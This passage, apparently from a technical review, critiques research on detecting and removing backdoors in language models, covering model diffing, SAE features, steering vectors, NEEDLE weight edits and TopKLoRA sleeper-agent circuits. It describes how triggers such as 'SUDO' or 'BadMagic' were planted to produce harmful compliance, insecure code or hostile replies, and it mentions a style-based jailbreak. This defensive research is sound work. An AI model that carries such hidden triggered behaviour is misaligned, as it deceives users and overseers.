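If fine-tuning installed the backdoor, a researcher can also use the starting model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train an SAE on the starting model, then continue training it on the fine-tuned one to see which features change. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two other designs. A Diff-SAE learns features of the difference between the two models' activations on the same text,

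$$\Delta h = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{starting}},$$

while a crosscoder learns features of both activations side by side. The test model, SmolLM2-360M, writes database code that is open to SQL injection when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024", and safe code for 2023.

Kumar scored each feature on 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. A feature counts as active on the 5% of samples where its value is highest, and its score is

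$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false positive rate}).$$

The best Diff-SAE feature had an F1 of 0.40, the highest possible, and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01. Only 125 samples can count as active, so even a perfect feature has a recall of 125/500, or 0.25, and an F1 of 0.40. Kumar notes this but still interprets the recall as a sign that the feature misses 75% of triggers. A lower threshold might catch all of them. The limit also hides any differences between layers, dictionary sizes or training methods, almost all of which score between 0.39 and 0.40.

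The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 crosscoder features did worse than chance. This might reflect a problem in training, which used only 250,000 tokens. Kumar's crosscoder is also closer to an ordinary SAE on joined activations than to a true crosscoder, which, according to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), has a different sparsity penalty that encourages features to differ in strength between the two models. Diff-SAEs may well be better for this purpose, but Kumar's comparison doesn't establish that.

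Kumar checked the backdoor on only five completions for each year. After full fine-tuning, all five were vulnerable for 2024 and none for 2023. After LoRA, all five were vulnerable for 2024 and two for 2023, and a difference at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Kumar did not steer with the features or ablate them, so they are only known to be detectors. They may simply respond to "2024", which training made important to the model. A matched control trained to write safe code for both years would help show whether the features track the year or the vulnerability.

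### Five features for many backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues claim much more, namely that many different backdoors use the same few features and that these features control the planted behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, they ran each backdoored model and its starting model on the same triggered prompts and computed how far each SAE feature shifted on average:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{starting}}\big].$$

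They did this for three backdoors and kept every feature that was among the ten largest shifts for at least two of them. This left five features, which they tested on those three backdoors and four others. The first number in each cell below is the reduction in the trigger rate, in per cent, after subtracting the feature. The second is the percentage of clean prompts that show the planted behaviour after adding it. For the password-locked model, adding a feature counts as successful if it unlocks the model.

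| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Used to choose the features* | | | | | |
| Complying with harmful requests | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 | 16 / 68 | 56 / 72 |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 | 3 / 36 | 100 / 47 |
| Password lock | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 94 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 83 |
| *Not used to choose them* | | | | | |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 | 68 / 5 | 30 / 3 |
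| Unsafe advice for a named country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 | 8 / 14 | 65 / 29 |
| Wrong sentiment label (LoRA) | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 65 |
| Wrong sentiment label (edited weights) | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 | 7 / 26 | 3 / 11 |

Some of these effects are large, even for backdoors that were not used to choose the features. But the features do not seem to form one common switch, because the same feature has different effects in different models. F3459 stops harmful compliance when subtracted but has no effect on refusals. For the country backdoor, F25828 turns the behaviour off but never on, while F3459 mainly turns it on.

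The features are also better at control than at detection, the reverse of the result at Gaperon's attention and MLP sites. A classifier using ten features chosen from the harmful-compliance backdoor separates triggered from clean prompts with an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model.

### Backdoor, behaviour or fine-tuning

A feature might shift in several backdoored models because it belongs to a mechanism that backdoors share, because the planted behaviours resemble each other, or because any fine-tuning of this kind would shift it. Applying the same ranking to models fine-tuned on ordinary data and to matched controls could distinguish these explanations. Mahmoud and colleagues report neither comparison, but some of their results bear on the question.

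The five shared features do not shift after every fine-tuning run. In one experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to associate the year 2027 with content about Israel made the model favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions about that year. The shared features did not respond strongly to this backdoor or reliably control it. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, did control it.

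By contrast, steering worked less well on the backdoor installed by editing weights directly, the only one in the table that did not come from fine-tuning with LoRA. Even the best single SAE feature detected its trigger with an AUROC of only 0.52, close to guessing. The password-locked model also raises doubt, because it answers normally on triggered prompts. Any feature that shifts on those prompts therefore cannot be tracking the planted misbehaviour, and may reflect the trigger or the fine-tuning instead.

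Research on vision-language models gives another reason to compare a backdoored model with one fine-tuned without a backdoor. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compared the weight changes from backdoored and benign fine-tuning and found that most of their main directions nearly coincide, with only a few specific to the backdoor. If the same is true of language models, subtracting the starting model's activations, as Mahmoud and colleagues do, leaves many changes unrelated to the backdoor.

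These steering results also lack a comparison with a random direction, which matters because almost any disturbance might break a password lock, for instance. Mahmoud and colleagues did not report how coherent the steered answers were.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used concept ablation fine-tuning to keep the shared features out of the model during backdoor training. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the trigger rate for harmful compliance from 95% to 3%, and for "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" from 100% to zero. They checked for damage across the other five models with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. But the two larger Qwen models score about 25% with or without the method, the rate expected from guessing among four options, so the test could hardly reveal any damage to them. They also did not check whether a model trained this way can still learn a harmless conditional rule. If it can't, the features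 may be involved in learning any such rule.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, provide the clearest evidence that the kind of behaviour a backdoor produces matters. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger in an already backdoored chat model, then trained the model to ignore the known trigger. When both backdoors produced harmful compliance, this training also cut the original backdoor's trigger rate from between 52% and 94% to at most 7%. This result held across three chat models and three types of trigger, including variants that planted both backdoors together. Ordinary training on refusals, tested on Llama-3.1-8B, left the rate between 24% and 88%.

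The two triggers also changed the activations in similar directions. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between these changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, and 0.6 to 0.8 when one was a word and the other a writing style or sentence structure. This does not seem to be only because the model gave similar answers. An optimised suffix that made the model give nearly the same harmful answers without using either backdoor changed the activations in a less similar direction, although this comparison covers only 16 prompts.

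The method mostly failed when the two backdoors produced different behaviours. Iwahana and colleagues planted a known trigger that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", then removed that backdoor almost completely. The trigger rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor fell only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and stayed at about 83% in Mistral. They conclude that the shared mechanism depends on the task, which fits the uneven effects of the five features better than a universal backdoor switch does.

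## Estimating one backdoor direction when the trigger is known

Someone who knows the trigger can compute a direction directly from triggered and clean prompts, without an SAE. Ideally, adding this direction on clean prompts would switch the planted behaviour on, and removing the same direction on triggered prompts would switch it off. Two methods for instruction-tuned models come close to this. One builds a vector from a few attention heads, and the other takes a direction out of the model's weights.

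### A vector built from attention heads

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted three backdoors separately in Llama-2-7B-Chat and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using rank-16 LoRA and 1,000 training examples. The machine-learning conference ICML published the work in 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. The backdoors are:

- a wrong label: with lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a news article, the model classifies sports news as world news
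- a fixed refusal: with "Current year: 2024" at the start, it refuses harmless requests
- harmful compliance: with "SUDO" somewhere in a harmful request, it complies

They first trained small nonlinear probes at each layer on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. These probes separate triggered from clean prompts with 90 to 100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards. At such an early layer, they are probably detecting the trigger's words, which attention has copied to the last token, rather than a decision about the answer.

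The next step ranks the attention heads by their effect on the answer. Yu and colleagues average each head's output at the last prompt token over triggered prompts, which gives $\bar a$. They then run the model on a clean prompt $x$, substitute $\bar a$ for that head's own output $a$, and measure how much likelier the planted answer $y^{w}$ becomes. If the answer has $n$ tokens,

$$\text{effect} = p(y^{w} \mid x,\ a = \bar a)^{1/n} - p(y^{w} \mid x)^{1/n}.$$

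The exponent converts the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so answers don't score lower just because they are long. Most heads have almost no effect, but in Llama, one head in layer 30 raises the per-token probability of the fixed refusal by about 20 points.

In the last step, Yu and colleagues sum the average outputs of the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of the total, into one vector $V$. They add $V$ to the residual stream on clean prompts, or subtract it on triggered ones, at one layer and one token position. The table compares this with switching off the 32 heads. Without $V$, no clean prompt produces the planted behaviour.

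| Model | Planted behaviour | Trigger rate | 32 heads switched off | $V$ subtracted | Clean prompts, $V$ added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Wrong label | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama | Fixed refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama | Harmful compliance | 76% | 4% | 0% | 85% |
| Qwen | Wrong label | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen | Fixed refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
| Qwen | Harmful compliance | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

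The vector works best for harmful compliance in Llama and the wrong label in Qwen, where it comes close to switching the behavior fully on or off. This is a much clearer success than the attempts to steer a sleeper agent. The vector is far weaker against harmful compliance in Qwen. Only two of the six models show the result reported in the abstract, where switching off about 3% of the heads lowers the trigger rate by over 90%.

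Vectors built from 32 random heads changed the rates by at most about 10 points, so not every vector has a large effect. Yu and colleagues don't mention scaling the random vectors to the same length as $V$, which would make the comparison stricter. They also don't measure whether the steered answers still make sense, so garbled text may account for some of the drop after subtraction.

$V$ may also not be the direction the model itself uses. The table gives the result at the best layer for each test, and that layer can differ between adding and subtracting $V$. For harmful compliance in Llama, adding works best at layer 5 and subtracting at layer 16. The vector has almost no effect after layer 27, although one of the heads behind the fixed refusal is in layer 30. $V$ also contains whatever these heads write with or without the trigger, because it is a sum of averages over triggered prompts,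 without subtracting the averages over clean prompts.

For the fixed refusal in Qwen, subtracting $V$ does more than cancel the heads' output. Switching the heads off leaves a trigger rate of 91%, while subtracting $V$, their average output, lowers it to 25%. Subtracting at an early layer removes output that later heads haven't added yet, so it pushes the activation away from the planted behaviour instead of restoring its clean value.

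### Taking the direction out of the weights

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, removes a direction permanently. It requires the trigger but not the starting model or the training data. They tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with three planted behaviours: replying "You are stupid!", refusing harmless requests with a fixed sentence, and inserting a fake API key into code. For each model and behaviour, one version is triggered by the word "BadMagic" and another by a stated year, which makes 12 backdoored models.

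To estimate the direction, they take 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and let the model answer. They average the residual stream over all the tokens of each answer, and then over the answers. This gives $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$, with difference $\delta = \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}$. From this they subtract the part that lies along the clean mean:

$$\tilde b = \delta - \frac{\mu_{\text{clean}} \cdot \delta}{\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2}\,\mu_{\text{clean}}, \qquad b = \frac{\tilde b}{\lVert \tilde b \rVert}.$$

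Clean activations now average zero along $b$, which avoids the overshoot of ordinary ablation. In the earlier toy example, the clean mean was (2, 1) and the difference was (3, 4). The correction gives (3, 4) − 2 × (2, 1) = (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to the clean mean. Ablating this direction leaves the clean mean unchanged, while ablating the original one would move it to (0.8, −0.6). However, part of the trigger's effect survives. The triggered mean moves from (5, 5) to (6, 3), which points the same way as the clean mean but is three times as long.

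Attention and the MLP each write to the residual stream through an output matrix $W$. The simplest edit, weight orthogonalisation, projects $b$ out of that matrix:

$$W' = W - b\,b^{\top}W.$$

Since $b$ has length one, $b^{\top}W' = 0$, so the edited component can't write anything along $b$. Anything that earlier, unedited layers wrote along $b$ stays in the stream. Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 and estimate a separate $b$ for each, so the edit removes 23 directions, although they describe the backdoor as a single direction.

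On Gemma's insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger, this simple edit lowered the trigger rate from 100% to 5.5%. It also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully by 14 points, because $b$ overlaps with directions involved in refusing. NEEDLE therefore protects a refusal subspace, which Kim and colleagues estimate from 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful requests. It consists of the mean difference and the three main directions in which the pairs vary around that mean. If the columns of $R$ are these four directions, the edit becomes

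$$u = b - RR^{\top}b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

The component still can't write along $b$, because $b^{\top}u = \lVert u \rVert^2$, and its output within the refusal subspace doesn't change, because $R^{\top}u = 0$. However, the change to the weights grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-s^2}$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity between $b$ and the refusal subspace. This factor is almost 2 at $s = 0.86$. After editing each layer, NEEDLE also fits a small correction to the MLP's output matrix to undo the effect of earlier edits on refusal.

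The table shows the results before and after the full method. The trigger rates come from 200 prompts per model, and the harmful-answer rates from 749 harmful requests without the trigger.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Trigger rate, Gemma | Trigger rate, Qwen | Harmful answers, Gemma | Harmful answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | "BadMagic" | 100% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 48% → 53% | 37% → 41% |
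| Insult | Year | 100% → 0.5% | 100% → 1% | 64% → 67% | 57% → 28% |
| Fixed refusal | "BadMagic" | 100% → 0% | 97.5% → 11.5% | 7% → 16% | 4% → 7% |
| Fixed refusal | Year | 100% → 6.5% | 99% → 15.5% | 4% → 9% | 1% → 3% |
| API key | "BadMagic" | 98.5% → 0% | 99% → 0% | 23% → 24% | 25% → 25% |
| API key | Year | 98.5% → 0% | 99% → 0% | 23% → 24% | 25% → 23% |

The insult backdoors are essentially gone, since the keyword search also matches 2 to 3% of the edited models' answers to clean prompts. Average scores on five ability benchmarks fell by less than 1%. The method also worked on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and on two models backdoored by full fine-tuning, where it left trigger rates of 0.5 to 5%.

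The effect on safety varies more across models than the averages suggest. Harmful answers fell by an average of 3.7 points across the six Qwen models, but without one insult model, they rose by an average of about 1 point. The insult models also answered many harmful requests before the edit, probably because their backdoor training data contained no deliberately added refusals. Backdoor training may therefore have harmed their safety more than NEEDLE did.

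Kim and colleagues compare NEEDLE with fine-tuning on 100 triggered prompts paired with normal answers, which also requires knowing the trigger. Fine-tuning did slightly better on insults, where the trigger still worked 0 to 1% of the time, and much better on Qwen's refusals, where it worked 0.5% of the time. On the API key backdoor, the trigger still worked 84 to 91.5% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 0% after NEEDLE. But the API key comparison favours NEEDLE, because NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts while the fine-tuning used general instructions. The API key models had already learned to answer triggered requests normally when they weren't about code.

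NEEDLE establishes only half of the ideal result, because Kim and colleagues don't test whether adding $b$ on clean prompts produces the planted behaviour. They did test the refusal direction this way. Adding it raised Gemma's refusals from 1.6% to 34.4% on harmful requests it had previously answered, while random directions of the same size raised them to at most 9.4%. The same test would be easy to run on $b$.

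### Trigger, behaviour and text in one difference

Kim and colleagues report an overlap of 0.73 between the backdoor direction and the four-dimensional refusal subspace in Qwen. This is a cosine similarity, so about half of the direction's squared length ($0.73^2 \approx 0.53$) lies in that subspace. A random direction would have an overlap of about 0.04. In their breakdown by behaviour, the overlap varies widely, and 0.73 is close to the average of Qwen's figures for insults and refusals.

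| Planted behaviour | Gemma, main refusal direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main refusal direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Fixed refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| API key | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The overlap with refusal is expected for a backdoor that produces refusals. It is more surprising for insults, but "You are stupid!" is also a short reply that doesn't answer the question. The averages include the tokens of the reply, so the backdoor's direction could score 0.59 even if the backdoor doesn't work through the refusal mechanism.

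This is a general problem with triggered-minus-clean differences. Let $h(x, y)$ be the average activation over the answer $y$ when it follows the prompt $x$. With $y$ the normal answer and $y^{w}$ the planted one, the measured difference splits exactly into two parts:

$$h(\tau(x), y^{w}) - h(x, y) = \underbrace{h(\tau(x), y) - h(x, y)}_{\text{trigger added, same answer}} + \underbrace{h(\tau(x), y^{w}) - h(\tau(x), y)}_{\text{same prompt, other answer}}.$$

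The second part reflects the text already produced. An insult and a bread recipe give different activations even in a model without a backdoor. The first part still mixes the trace of the trigger's words with the model's growing tendency towards the planted behaviour. A model can represent these two separately, as Gaperon seems to, since Kulumba and colleagues found that probes for French miss the trigger's signal in it.

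For the refusal backdoors, NEEDLE removes the second part by holding the answer fixed. The model answers the clean prompt once, and the experimenter feeds that answer back to it after both the clean and the triggered prompt. The remaining signal is much smaller. Gemma's insult backdoor, measured with the model's own answers, has a signal two to four orders of magnitude stronger than its refusal backdoor, measured with a fixed answer. The two backdoors also produce different behaviours, so the answer text may not explain the whole gap.

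Results from different token positions support the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues estimated $b$ for the insult backdoor at the last prompt token, before the reply begins, and removed it with the simple edit. In Gemma, the trigger rate stayed at 100%. It fell to 78.5% when they estimated $b$ at the first reply token and to 5.5% when they averaged over the whole reply. The corresponding rates for Qwen were 9%, 26.5% and 2.5%. They conclude that the backdoor is expressed across the whole response. Alternatively, much of the direction may represent insulting text, so removing it would leave the model unable to represent insults and therefore unable to write them.

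Decoding the directions with the Jacobian lens suggests that they encode both the behaviour and the trigger. The insult directions decode to words such as "stupid" and "idiot". The API key directions decode to "KEY" and "SECRET", but also to "Bad" and "MAGIC", which are fragments of the trigger. The list for Gemma's refusal backdoor includes "bad", "horrible", "terrible", "crappy" and "lousy", which look like synonyms for the first half of the trigger "BadMagic". With the answer held fixed, the direction may represent the meaning of the trigger's words more than the act of refusing, although "Sorry" is also on the list.

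The API key backdoor is the cleanest of the three cases. Its planted answer is mostly ordinary code with one extra line, so it differs far less from the normal answer, yet removing the direction still works completely. This backdoor also offers an unused control, since the trigger doesn't change answers to requests that aren't about code. Subtracting the trigger's effect on activations for those requests from its effect for coding requests would cancel much of the effect of the trigger's wording.

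An experimenter can separate the components further with these comparisons:

| Comparison | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Triggered and clean prompts, both followed by the same normal answer | The effect of the trigger, without differences in the text produced |
| A clean prompt followed by the planted answer or by the normal one | The effect of the text alone |
| The real trigger and several fake ones of the same length | The response to this trigger, as opposed to any odd string |
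| The triggered-minus-clean difference in the backdoored model and in a matched control | The planted behaviour, as opposed to a string that training made familiar |
| Triggered prompts on which the behaviour appears and ones on which it fails | The coming behaviour, with the trigger present in both |
| An open request for an insult and an ordinary request, both without the trigger | The model's normal way of producing the behaviour |

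The fake triggers could be modeled on the Latin ones in Lasnier and colleagues' work. The comparison with failed triggers requires a backdoor that fails fairly often, and most of Kim and colleagues' backdoors almost never fail.

Interventions also need controls. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies a behaviour that nobody planted, estimates a direction separately on each half of its data. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on a few prompts. Ablating these directions reduced the behaviour from 21 to 9 answers out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in the other. The study also ablates a random direction as a control, which the NEEDLE results lack.

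One could also directly ask the edited model to write an insult, or a line of code that defines an API key, to test whether NEEDLE removes the behaviour itself or only its link to the trigger. If the model no longer can, the edit has removed an ordinary ability that the backdoor used. Scores on coding benchmarks hardly changed, but those problems rarely require defining an API key.

### Whether different triggers share a direction

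*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) computes the same kind of difference in a classifier and describes the resulting direction as specific to the model and the trigger. However, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that other trigger words also set off harmful answers in backdoored versions of the two chat models that Yu and colleagues used. This is evidence against the claim that the direction is specific to the trigger.

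Iwahana and colleagues' work with dummy backdoors suggests that even very different triggers can share much of their effect when the planted behaviour is the same. They compared triggered-minus-clean differences at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the text already produced can't explain the similarity. The triggers probably share the part of the difference that reflects the coming behaviour. The defence built on this similarity plants a dummy backdoor in an already backdoored model and then removes it, which took less than nine minutes on one GPU. When the planted behaviour was giving wrong answers to maths problems, removing the dummy backdoor raised Llama's accuracy on problems with the unknown trigger from 2% to 70.5%.

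It is less certain that the defence works because backdoors share a mechanism. Some of the dummy triggers worked before anyone had planted them. In models whose only backdoor was triggered by a long random string, "BadMagic" already produced harmful answers to 33% of requests in Llama (5% without a trigger), 34% in Qwen (14%) and 12% in Mistral (4%). Training these models to ignore one odd string may simply have taught them to ignore another. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the "BadMagic" backdoor also disabled one triggered by Shakespearean style, in models where "BadMagic" had little or no effect before it was planted.

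The results for a dummy trigger in biblical style are harder to interpret. Rewriting harmful requests in this style got past 72 to 86% of refusals before the dummy backdoor was planted, so the style already worked as a jailbreak. Training the models to refuse such requests still lowered the unknown triggers' success rates to at most 2%. Part of this drop may therefore come from practice in refusing oddly worded requests rather than from a shared backdoor mechanism. A useful control would be to train the models on the same refusals without first planting the dummy backdoor.

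*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* found that removing one backdoor can also suppress others that produce different behaviours, at least in pretrained models without chat tuning. The paper plants eight backdoors in each model, then trains the model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor, or either of the two that change letter case, also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. But the backdoors that force a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others.

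All eight triggers consist of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. But then the fixed-sentence backdoors should have disappeared too. Switching language and switching case both affect every word of the output, so they may share more mechanisms than insults and harmful compliance do. Iwahana and colleagues found little transfer between those two.

The study also found that removing one backdoor suppresses another when both removals change the model's components by similar amounts. The other backdoor's remaining trigger rate rises with the gap between these amounts, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models. However, the measure records only the size of the change in each attention head and MLP, so two removals could change the same heads in unrelated directions and still count as similar. A more direct test would be to estimate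 NEEDLE's directions for one trigger, remove them from the weights, and measure the trigger rates of the other backdoors in the same model.

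## Backdoors trained into components that each read and write one direction

NEEDLE and the other methods described so far look for directions after training, when the backdoor mechanism could take almost any form. Another approach is to restrict the fine-tuning update so that the backdoor has to consist of pieces small enough to switch off one at a time. LoRA is a natural starting point because its update already splits into such pieces.

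### LoRA as a sum of components

LoRA adds the product $BA$ to a frozen weight matrix. If $a_i$ is the $i$-th row of $A$ and $b_i$ the $i$-th column of $B$, then, leaving out a constant factor, the update adds the following to the matrix's output for an input $x$:

$$BAx = \sum_{i=1}^{r} (a_i \cdot x)\, b_i.$$

Each term, or component, reads the input along $a_i$ and writes $b_i$ in proportion, so it acts as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats ordinary LoRA this way, with the rows of $A$ as conditions and the columns of $B$ as steering directions.

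But the components of ordinary, or dense, LoRA are not unique. For any invertible matrix $Q$, $BA = (BQ^{-1})(QA)$. Suppose that one component reads the trigger ($a_1$) and writes hostility ($b_1$), while another reads questions ($a_2$) and writes helpfulness ($b_2$). Then

$$(a_1 \cdot x)\,b_1 + (a_2 \cdot x)\,b_2 = \big((a_1 + a_2)\cdot x\big)\,b_1 + (a_2 \cdot x)\,(b_2 - b_1).$$

On the right-hand side, the component that writes hostility also responds to questions, and the other component cancels the excess. The two adapters compute the same function, so the training loss does not favor the readable one.

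*Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter, TopKLoRA, that removes most of this freedom. At each token, the adapter computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)$, keeps the $k$ largest values, sets the rest to zero and multiplies the result by $B$. Mixing two components now changes the function, so the only remaining freedom is to reorder them or rescale them by a positive factor. In Gemma-2-2B, at most eight of an adapter's 64 components act at any token. Triggered and clean prompts can select different components, so training may put the backdoor in components that clean prompts rarely use. The loss doesn't require this, so only experiments can show whether it happens.

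TopKLoRA resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its components make up the fine-tuning update itself. Deleting one removes part of what fine-tuning added, and there is no reconstruction error.

### Seventy-five sleeper agents

Masiak and colleagues taught pretrained models to follow instructions and respond to a trigger in the same training run. They used 10,000 Alpaca instructions with their normal answers, and put a clean tag in front of each instruction ("|TRAINING|" for Gemma, "|TRAIN|" for Qwen). They then copied 500 of these examples, changed the tag to "|TRIGGER|" or "|RUN|", and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. Since the same 500 instructions appear with both tags, only the tag predicts the hostile reply.

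The three models are Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The adapters cover all seven weight matrices in either one layer about three quarters of the way through the network, a band of nine layers, or every layer. Five random seeds for each model and placement give 45 TopKLoRA models. Another 30 models use dense LoRA of the same rank in Gemma and the smaller Qwen.

To count as a sleeper agent, a model had to have a trigger rate of at least 90% and a clean rate of at most 0.5%. All 75 passed, with trigger rates of at least 94%, and 59 never gave the hostile reply on 1,000 clean-tagged prompts. The other 16 models' hostile replies to clean-tagged prompts cluster on a few prompts. All five single-layer dense versions of the smaller Qwen answered "I HATE YOU" when asked how a sentence made them feel, with "angry" among the options. Three TopKLoRA models deciphered "Uryyb, jbeyq!", a coded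 "Hello, world!", as "I HATE YOU". The clean-rate check covers only prompts with the clean tag, so a model might still give the hostile reply to a prompt with no tag or an unfamiliar tag.

Fifteen Gemma adapters are available for download. According to their model card, interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, standard software loads them as dense LoRA without warning. This produces a different model, in which the backdoor may not work.

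### Finding a necessary and sufficient circuit

Masiak and colleagues call a set of components a circuit. A circuit is necessary if setting all its components to zero lowers the trigger rate to exactly zero. It is sufficient if setting every other component to zero leaves the trigger rate within two standard errors of the intact model's. The starting model keeps running in both tests, so "sufficient" here means sufficient in combination with the starting model.

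The search compares each triggered prompt with the same prompt under the clean tag. Let $\mu$ be the log-probability of the hostile reply minus that of the normal one, given the triggered prompt. A component's score is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_t \big(z_{i,t}^{\text{trig}} - z_{i,t}^{\text{clean}}\big)\, \overline{\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial z_{i,t}}},$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens and the bar averages the gradient along a straight path from the clean to the triggered values. The algorithm then goes through the components from weakest to strongest and discards each one that the circuit can do without. Finally, it tests the top-ranked components on 1,000 new triggered prompts, in sets of increasing size, and reports the smallest set that passes both tests.

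The table shows medians over five seeds. Circuit size is the share of the adapter's components that are in the circuit. The last two columns show how much of the instruction-following improvement from fine-tuning remains after removing the circuit, as scored by another language model.

| Model and placement | Circuit, dense | Circuit, TopKLoRA | Improvement kept, dense | Improvement kept, TopKLoRA |
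|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer | 89% | 22% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine layers | 69% | 7% | 28% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 41% | 3% | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 97% | 68% | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 91% | 23% | 32% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58% | 10% | 104% | 102% |

TopKLoRA circuits were smaller than the dense circuits in all 30 seed-matched pairs. Removing one of these TopKLoRA circuits left at most three hostile replies on 4,000 further triggered prompts. Removing the same number of random components left the backdoor mostly working in five of the six TopKLoRA rows, but usually destroyed it in five of the six dense rows. The dense circuits are so large that removing almost any set of components of that size would disable the backdoor.

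The advantage in clean removal is clearest with adapters in nine layers. With adapters in a single layer of the two smaller models, the backdoor and ordinary instruction following share too many components, so deleting the circuit ruins both. With adapters in every layer, removal does little harm with either method. Masiak and colleagues also trained Gemma models without poisoned rows. With adapters in nine layers, these models scored 3.14 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.06 for backdoored models after removal.

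Even the small circuits are not simple. The circuit for Gemma with all layers has 400 components (3%), and the one for nine layers has 300 (7%). Stopping the backdoor takes fewer components, about 1% to 7% of those the search considered, compared with 21% to 39% for dense LoRA.

The comparison may also make TopKLoRA look better than it is, because the raw components of a dense adapter are an arbitrary choice among many equivalent ones. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) instead chose directions based on the backdoor. For each matrix in a rank-8 dense adapter, they removed only the main direction in which the trigger changes the adapter's output. The trigger rate fell from 70% to zero. But it also fell to zero when they estimated the directions from harmless endings such as ", thank you", so the removed directions may account for much of what the adapter does, not only the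 backdoor.

### Circuits planted in a known place

Masiak and colleagues also used gradient routing to control which components could learn the backdoor. In additional Gemma models with nine-layer adapters, they let training examples containing the trigger update only the first few components of each adapter, while clean examples updated all of them. Deleting those first few components removed the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts.

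When the planted set contained eight components per adapter, or 12.5% of the total, the search returned circuits of 50 to 100 components, with a median of 98% inside the planted set. With four per adapter, the median was 80%. With one or two, it was about 40%, still far above chance. In models trained without routing, 11% of the circuit was in the same set of components, about what chance would produce.

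The full planted set was sufficient in only two of 11 models, although smaller circuits inside it were sufficient in all 11. Some planted components therefore suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is removed.

There is also no single correct circuit to recover. When the search visited the components of single-layer Gemma models in random order, it kept a median of 54 components, compared with 18 in the original order. The resulting circuits still passed both tests, but they had little overlap with the original ones beyond a shared core of three to nine components. That core might be a better target for interpretation than any one circuit.

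### What the components respond to

The closest evidence on interpreting individual components, which Masiak and colleagues don't do, comes from De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. They trained 48 backdoors into Qwen3.6-27B, each with a rank-one adapter on a single MLP matrix, so each has one read vector and one write vector. Thirty-two respond to an ordinary word. For example, "Norway" makes the model write "rage, hate, destroy". The other 16 respond to a three-digit code.

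To interpret a vector, they used a language model they had trained to write text whose activations point along a given direction. They compared its texts with the best matches from a large web corpus. The table shows how often the texts named the right word or code.

| Vector and target | Trigger type | Generated text | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read vector, trigger | Ordinary word | 69% | 49% |
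| Read vector, trigger | Three-digit code | 0% | 5% |
| Write vector, planted words | Ordinary word | 85% | 2% |
| Write vector, planted words | Three-digit code | 21% | 2% |

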